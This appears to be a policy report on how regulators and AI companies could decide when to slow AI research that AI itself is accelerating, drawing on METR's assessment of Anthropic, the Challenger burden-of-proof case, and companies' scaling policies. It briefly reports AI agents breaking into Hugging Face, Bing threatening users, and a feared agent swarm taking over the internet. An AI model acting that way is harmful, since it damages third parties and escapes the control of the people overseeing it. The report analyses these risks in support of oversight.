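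Koh and Sanguanmoo favour an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast a technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that, in their model, no other policy both protects against the worst case and remains one the regulator would want to follow later. But they assume the regulator wants what society wants, so the proof doesn't cover an agency that keeps a restriction because it enjoys the power.

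A pause can also let someone less careful take the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay stating that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A three-month pause by one company might therefore change who leads. The company can resume training whenever it likes, but by then the new leader may have made safety decisions that affect everyone. A leading country may have a larger margin. Gan uses an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing.

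Even without a rival, a pause helps only if the company uses the time well. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, which stops during a pause, from the danger of running the current one, which continues. If the company gives all its computing power to customers during the pause, it faces the same danger when it resumes training, after extra months of risk from the current model. If it uses all of it for safety research, the danger at a given level of capability halves every 2.9 months in Gan's main scenario, and reducing it to roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe per month takes at least 17 months. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

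Some steps are easy to reverse because they have little effect. Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since the company's other research continues. The model behind this estimate probably underestimates the effect slightly. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the company's 14-day waiting period, comparing it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

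That criticism is fair if the wait is supposed to slow a takeoff by itself. But Lifland sees some value in the wait as practice, and according to *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a trial has value only if it changes what the firm can do at the later decision. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the tools for deliberately slowing progress across the frontier do not yet exist. A 14-day wait could help create those tools if outsiders check that the company keeps to it and staff learn how to enforce a longer one. Only leaving a model idle for two weeks would not make the company better prepared for a longer wait.

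## What acceleration evidence shows, and to whom

Better evidence normally changes an actor's estimate of the probability of a takeoff without changing the actor's evidence threshold. But two actors with the same threshold may still need different triggers (observable events, named in advance, that set off an action) because they can't observe the same things.

Suppose an employee of an AI company and a government official agree that a certain step is worth taking at 30%, and both start out thinking that the chance of a takeoff is 10%. By Bayes' rule,

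odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing it in a takeoff ÷ chance of seeing it otherwise).

The employee sees internal measurements that are nine times as likely in a takeoff as without one, which raises the odds of a takeoff from 1:9 to 9:9, or a probability of 50%. The official sees a censored summary that is only three times as likely in a takeoff as without one, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. The employee should act and the official shouldn't, only because they have seen different evidence.

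A summary can lose this much information and still be true. Suppose the strong measurements turn up 90% of the time in a takeoff and 10% of the time otherwise, and that in another 20% of cases without a takeoff, the company sees a mild speedup with some ordinary cause. If it publishes the same sentence in every case ("AI is making our research faster"), the sentence's likelihood ratio is 90 to 30. The official's 25% is then an average of two equally likely cases. An employee who knew the details would put the chance of a takeoff at 50% if the strong measurements had turned up, and at zero if the company had seen only the mild speedup.

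The official could lower the threshold to 25% to keep up with the employee, but would then be acting on a 25% chance even after seeing all the evidence, although the consequences of acting or waiting haven't changed. A more informative trigger than the summary would be better, such as a finding by an evaluator who has seen the measurements.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the closest thing yet to such a finding. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes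 METR as writing that Anthropic also gave them forecasts of a future model's performance. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they did not try the unreleased models and did not ask to.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

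The result is less certain than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would be hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. More models are also scoring near the maximum on the benchmarks.

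Some of the acceleration shows up only in data from inside the developer. METR could place unreleased models on its graph by the date most Anthropic employees got access to them. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models rule this out. They don't rule out a jump combined with a faster pace. LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If that reading is correct, some of the 1.9-fold acceleration came from an event that may not repeat.

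### What caused the speedup

A faster pace is much stronger evidence of a takeoff if AI is causing it. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

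Reinforcement learning is a plausible rival explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak for anyone to credit them. Anthropic's models showed no speedup in 2024 and a single one in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. On this account each company sped up once, and the industry as a whole has not sped up twice.

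Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the public graph is consistent with both and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. The evidence that might distinguish the two explanations is in the redacted material, which only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### How much a redacted report is worth

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists several things METR saw but could not describe, including the reasons for crediting AI, key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check the analysis behind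 that finding.

The redactions are weak evidence of a takeoff. Anthropic said that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, and it would have that reason with or without a takeoff. Outsiders can use METR's conclusion instead, but its value depends on how far they can trust METR's judgement. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026), though it does accept free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities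 and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

An official who relies on METR's report is trusting one small team, and no other team has seen the same evidence. None of this suggests that METR exaggerated. If anything, its dependence on access would tempt it to go easy on the company.

Complete access would not have produced certainty. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remain very unsure how to combine it. The employee in the example was therefore right not to go above 50%.

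### Two earlier risk reports

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a real case of a summary that lost something important. According to Benzinga (2026), a financial news service, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. The company also said it was now less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

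METR read the private version of the report. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

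An official who had planned to act at a doubling would have read the public sentence and waited, perhaps for months, even though the company thought it might already have passed that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A range of, say, 1.6 to 2.3 would have been far more useful to the official than a statement that the number was below a threshold.

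METR had been harsher about the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In its original review, METR wrote that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected to the small sample, coarse answer options and question framing of a survey on how employees used the model, which was part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

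The problem in February was non-public evidence rather than redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and survey results, and mentions no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence had come in since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Such evidence takes time to accumulate after release, so it would be no help in judging a model that has spent two weeks inside the company.

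### From a doubling of progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times faster to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Capability depends on both computing power and software. A software improvement that halves the computing needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so the growth rates of the two can be added. If software used to supply half of the growth and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of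 it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour L and experimental computing C matter about equally, so the pace of software progress is proportional to L^½ × C^½ (a Cobb-Douglas function). If C stays fixed, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the gain might have to be around tenfold, as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days for each day that passes outside. That is much more useful than ten times as many staff, who would have to divide the work and coordinate. Redwood Research calls this speedup "serial labor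 acceleration", and in April 2026 thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even fourfold.

Small changes in the assumptions change the answer a lot. In the table, software accounts for half of normal progress, and the last step is left out.

| Speedup of overall progress due to AI | Required speedup of software progress | Labour gain if labour and computing matter equally | Labour gain if labour has a weight of 70% |
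| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

The row for 1.7 is the AI Futures Project's reading of METR's figures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if progress is about 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. The equal weights for labour and computing are a simplification, and Cotra says the true gain could be substantially more or less than tenfold. The whole calculation also assumes that a steady rise in AECI reflects a steady rise in underlying capability.

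Informal reports by Anthropic staff of an about twelvefold gain are weak support for the estimate, though Cotra finds them encouraging. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, participants gave a median answer that AI had made them three times as fast, but they said it had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw reasons to doubt even those answers. People who say they are twelve times as fast may mean that they finish some tasks in a twelfth of the time.

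The direction of the argument is much more reliable than the number. If computing power didn't speed up and AI helps mainly by doing researchers' work, the gain in labour has to be larger than the gain in progress. Anyone who hears "twice as fast" and pictures employees getting twice as much done is probably underestimating how much the work has changed. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has now crossed the acceleration threshold in its own safety policy.

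### From faster research to a takeoff

A doubling that levels off would not be much of a takeoff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling contradicts the view that a shortage of computing power would make extra labour useless. The shortage could still limit progress later, and some new methods may emerge only from ever larger training runs, which extra labour can't replace.

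Davidson argues against sceptics that if AI's labour did not cause the speedup, ordinary research effort must have produced more progress than people expected, which also makes the feedback loop stronger. That would apply to nostalgebraist's explanation, but less so if reinforcement learning was a one-off gain. The roughly straight lines before and after each company's speedup look more like a one-off gain than a process that feeds on itself, although a year of noisy data can't distinguish the two well.

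People changed their views by very different amounts in response to the same published report. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish forecaster on the AI Futures Project's team, had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all expect one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. Mowshowitz barely changed his position, arguing that people inside the companies had been saying for months that their private information was alarming, and that outsiders should already have taken this into account. His argument is sound in principle, since what insiders do and say is evidence about what they have seen. But given the companies' commercial incentives, insiders' alarm deserves less weight than the measurements themselves would.

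### Evidence that outsiders can check

OpenAI gave outsiders firmer evidence in November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on.

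In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had plotted, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A minister can see the same data points as an OpenAI employee, and anyone can repeat the fit.

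The minister still can't see why the line bends. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, another LessWrong user, offers an explanation in which AI didn't speed up the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim this definitely happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline explanation. Later models could help test it, because the decline should slow again once a backlog runs out, whereas improvements driven by AI should continue or speed up.

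Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in reply to OpenAI and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. This may be why public measures disagree. OpenAI's loss breaks sharply from its trend, while two indexes of overall capability do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggested on December 5 that the measures disagree because models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Loss is measured one token at a time, while a benchmark scores an answer that may follow pages of reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual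 reports.

A modest public signal could move the official who was at 25% after reading a summary above the 30% threshold. If the break in OpenAI's loss is 1.5 times as likely in a takeoff as without one, the odds rise from 1:3 to 1:2 and the probability to 33%. If gw's explanation makes the break about equally likely either way, the official should stay at 25%. The official should multiply the two ratios only if the pieces of evidence are separate. Figures from two companies overlap less than two measurements from Anthropic would, but both companies could have sped up for the same ordinary reason.

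## Who has to prove what

If the threshold for acting is a 30% chance of a takeoff, an official who puts the chance at 25% knows not to act yet. A committee or company board often has only a wide range of estimates, because its members disagree or the evidence is missing. If that range includes the threshold, the group needs a burden of proof, which is a rule about which side must produce the evidence and which side loses if neither does.

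A government could set either of two rules for a large training run. Under "continue unless shown dangerous", the company may train unless the government shows that the probability of a takeoff is above 30%. Under "stop unless shown safe", the company may train only if it shows that the probability is below 30%.

| Probability of a takeoff that the evidence supports | Continue unless shown dangerous | Stop unless shown safe |
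| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% to 15% | Continue | Continue |
| 40% to 60% | Stop | Stop |
| 10% to 60% | Continue | Stop |

Both rules use the same figure but give opposite results in the last row. The evidence from 2026 closely resembles that row. For example, reasonable analyses of Anthropic's benchmark scores put its speedup between 1.1 and 2.9.

In practice, the burden of proof often comes with a demanding standard. If the government would have to show a probability above 90%, or the company would have to show one below 1%, whichever side has the burden loses every case in between.

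### The Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to close a joint in time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight were at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had blown past the first of the two rings in a joint. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

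Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected strongly. One said he was appalled, and another, Lawrence Mulloy, said Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that NASA might be unable to fly until April. Roger Boisjoly, one of two engineers who kept arguing against the launch, could not quantify the danger. After a half-hour break, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven crew members died.

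Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, the reverse of a normal review. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, changed his position after a colleague told him to put on his management hat. Lund remembered the evening the same way as Boisjoly: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

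Nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of them did not fail even on that flight. Under the usual burden of proof, somebody would have had to show that the joints worked near freezing. Mulloy had two tests at 30°F, but they used a test device instead of a real joint, and the coldest test he knew of that included the putty around the seals was at 40°F. Under that burden, NASA would probably have waited, given the same data and forecast.

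The data were also more informative than the people on the call realised. Managers had compared temperatures only among flights with O-ring damage, and those flights showed no pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. (This overstates the evidence a little, since we are choosing where to divide warm from cold after seeing the results.)

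So the engineers could have shown that cold made damage much more likely, but not that it would destroy the shuttle. They lost the argument because the standard of proof was so high, as well as because the burden of proof was on them. They also lacked the means to make a stronger case. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back, and had warned Thiokol's management that it was not supporting the team working on the seals. An outside evaluator is in a similar position if they have to prove that a takeoff is under way using only what the company chooses to share.

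The Commission attributed the launch to more than the burden of proof. It found that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer", and that the most senior officials never heard about the engineers' objections. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about them.

The Commission formally criticized NASA for appearing to require proof of danger, but that criticism concerned a different contractor, Rockwell, and a different hazard, ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that it was safe to launch with so much ice. NASA launched anyway, and the Commission determined that the ice did not cause the accident. A rule of "stop unless shown safe" would have saved the crew, but it would have stopped the launch because of the ice alone, and a rule that strict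 would probably stop many safe flights too. NASA could also have waited for warmer weather without a competitor taking its place, but an AI company that waits may be overtaken.

### Precaution and the evidence dilemma

"Stop unless shown safe" is a strong version of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a milder version, under which governments should not put off cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage because of scientific uncertainty. Anyone who would act before the evidence is conclusive accepts this milder version. The strong version is open to Sunstein's objection that inaction also carries risks.

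The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the principle in their book *AI Snake Oil*. Casper and colleagues quote them as writing that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) are not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on such estimates. But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is small either. The lack of data is therefore no reason to put the burden of proof on one side, and the case for letting development continue needs a different argument, such as the harm of restricting a useful technology.

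The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, again describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting for conclusive data. The 2025 edition described the downside of acting early as wasted preparation, while the new edition describes it as the risk that governments may entrench measures that don't work, which is more serious because it lasts. A useless rule can be hard to repeal once companies have built departments to comply with it and an agency exists to enforce it.

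The dilemma is worst when the only options are a sweeping measure and doing nothing. Governments can partly resolve it by choosing measures that produce evidence. A dispute about AI policy that began in 2024 is largely about how much such measures help.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that policymakers should require strong evidence of the risks before pursuing "highly committal policy". Their strongest premise is that such measures are expensive and hard to undo, so a mistake would be serious. They also called for research on marginal risk (the danger AI adds to what already exists) and for a blueprint for how policy should respond to different conditions, which could include triggers like those this report discusses.

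Casper and colleagues object that the evidence comes from a biased process. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a system can work well for years before its first disaster. If governments wait for evidence that companies mostly control, the companies can delay regulation by withholding it.

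Companies may also avoid creating the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning businesses that an employee's email about a design flaw may later help somebody suing the company. The same worry could discourage an AI company from measuring how much its models speed up research. A rule that lets companies continue unless their work is shown to be dangerous rewards them for not measuring. Requiring them to stop unless the work is shown to be safe gives them a reason to measure, but also a reason to publish only the reassuring results.

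Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 aims for process rules include registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and access to unredacted documents for the authorities.

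The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Neither argues that a government should shut down an industry on suspicion alone. Both want model evaluations, monitoring and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani and colleagues give regulators no particular role in any of these.

The threshold formula supports part of each argument, since a reporting requirement needs much less evidence than a national shutdown. But the threshold depends on B as well as C, so we can't determine how much evidence a measure needs just by classifying it as "highly committal" or "process". Registration is a process rule, and Casper and colleagues seem right to call its downside practically negligible. But requiring a company to finish a six-month assessment before each training run is also a process rule, and it could slow the company as much as a ban would.

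Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. A note was later added to the article that some authors had unlisted affiliations. These affiliations are a good reason to check the authors' claims about what is feasible, but they don't refute the premise about costly and irreversible measures.

### Is there already enough evidence?

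Some people think the case for stopping is already made. Lifland and the rest of the AI Futures Project want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations on an international slowdown. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, also calls for a halt. Its page *Will there be warning shots?* argues against waiting for an unmistakable warning, because an AI capable of defeating humanity would not give one, and people could blame a smaller disaster on something else, such as the terrorist who used the AI. The page describes the response to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug."

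That prediction proved partly wrong in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei wrote that two developments had convinced him to slow down. AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was playing a growing role in building the next generation, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed that development should slow, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations. However, it is much easier for these leaders to agree in public than to slow down.

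Amodei favours pacing but rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in the passage from his November essay that Lifland quotes. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, while training continues. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks extra time is more useful now because today's models are far more informative.

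David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The phrase normally means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests, for instance through rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

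Others want demonstrated harm, or at least a measured risk, before anyone acts. When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued the same year that governments should not create new rules until they understand the marginal risks. Both statements predate the 2026 evidence of acceleration, so either man may have changed his view since.

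Lifland and Amodei's main factual dispute is about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland expects the work to take many years. They largely agree about whether AI is speeding up its own development, so better measurements of that acceleration won't resolve their dispute, but progress in alignment research, or a lack of it, might.

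People also disagree about what the Hugging Face break-in shows. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the incident would not satisfy anyone who wants proof of serious harm. But he worries that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident's strength as evidence depends on whether that extrapolation is sound.

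Both sides also worry about an authoritarian state building the most powerful AI first. If talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. But Lifland thinks a pause could help bring about a deal, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible. Martin attributes the companies' preference for pacing to the industry's fatalistic assumption that someone will eventually build whatever is possible.

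Sacks's charge is also about costs: who would bear them and who would profit. If the plan protected Anthropic from smaller competitors, that would add to C and be a reason to give Amodei's own testimony about acceleration less weight. It would not show that a takeoff is unlikely, and outsiders can check some of the evidence without trusting him.

People who agreed on all of this could still differ over who bears the burden of proof. The AI Futures Project wants to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely." Amodei writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If nobody learns anything decisive about whether safe AI is possible, development stops under the first rule but continues under the second, and the company itself decides whether the evidence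 warrants stopping.

Amodei's proposed legislation would take some of that judgement away from companies. They would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". That wording seems to put the burden of proof on the government, although the companies would have to supply much of the evidence.

Putting the burden of proof on companies would work only if someone could judge whether they had shown a model to be safe. Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is ready for this, and expects officials to face contested judgement calls however the rule is written. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power companies can use for AI research. Officials would still have to justify the cap and check that companies obeyed it, but neither they nor the companies would have to prove that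 a particular model is safe or dangerous.

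## When developers should slow their own research

Frontier developers are the obvious candidates to act first because their staff see evidence of acceleration months before outsiders do. They can also pause one part of their research while the rest continues, and resume it if the alarm was false. A government seeking the same delay would have to find out what was happening and then issue an order that could survive a legal challenge.

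A company with inside information may have enough evidence to act before others do, but that doesn't mean it should act on less evidence than they would. It should act on weak evidence only if the step requires little sacrifice and does some good. It should want strong evidence before it gives up capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) for a year.

### Steps short of stopping

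The table runs roughly from the mildest internal step to the most severe.

| Step | What the company gives up | What continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move computing power to safety research | Some capabilities experiments | All other research |
| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | The new model's help during the wait | Research with the previous model |
| Restrict who can use a model internally, and where | Speed and convenience | Work with other models |
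| Require a written safety argument before training continues | Staff time, and more if the argument fails | Training that passes |
| Delay a large training run | An earlier next model | Small experiments and work with current models |
| Stop capabilities research | Probably the company's lead | Safety research and sales of existing models |

Moving computing power to safety research is the easiest of these to try. In Cotra's simple model, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power available for experiments. A company that moved a tenth of that computing power would slow software progress by only about 5%, while moving half would slow it by about 29%. The smaller move could make sense even if a takeoff were fairly unlikely, since the safety research would be useful anyway. OpenAI has already accepted a similar loss of computing power. Its new monitoring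 of models has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Requiring a written safety argument sets no fixed delay, because training waits until the argument is good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company hopes these documents will become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use, but calls that an aspiration for now.

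Holding back a public release isn't in the table because it doesn't necessarily slow research. The company can keep using the model internally, and a takeoff could happen entirely with models the public never sees.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, defines a threshold for automated AI research. The version that took effect on July 8 gives two ways to cross it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

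- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The earlier rate means both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
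- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one. In the policy's example, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times.

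The first two conditions need relatively little evidence. Anthropic can act on a forecast, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration easily meets that standard. The third condition is more demanding. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count a constant or slowing rate of progress, even if progress would be far slower without AI. If good ideas were running out and the pace would have halved, but AI brought it back to normal, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might continue. That makes sense if the aim is to detect a takeoff. But the company would depend on AI for half its progress, and the pace could rise quickly if the shortage of ideas eased.

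Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down, and the measures it plans could make a takeoff safer without slowing it. The company plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search those logs for threats, and assess its models' behaviour systematically. It also aims to become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. It will publish the results in risk reports, with outside review.

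Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a comparable model, or will soon have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

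Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which may be the most likely situation because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the policy, Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it would use its own judgement at the time.

Anthropic's earlier policy went further. Semafor's *anthropic eases ai safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had pledged to stop training a model above a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The pledge was also weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider giving personal views, points out that the company had always reserved the right to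 revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

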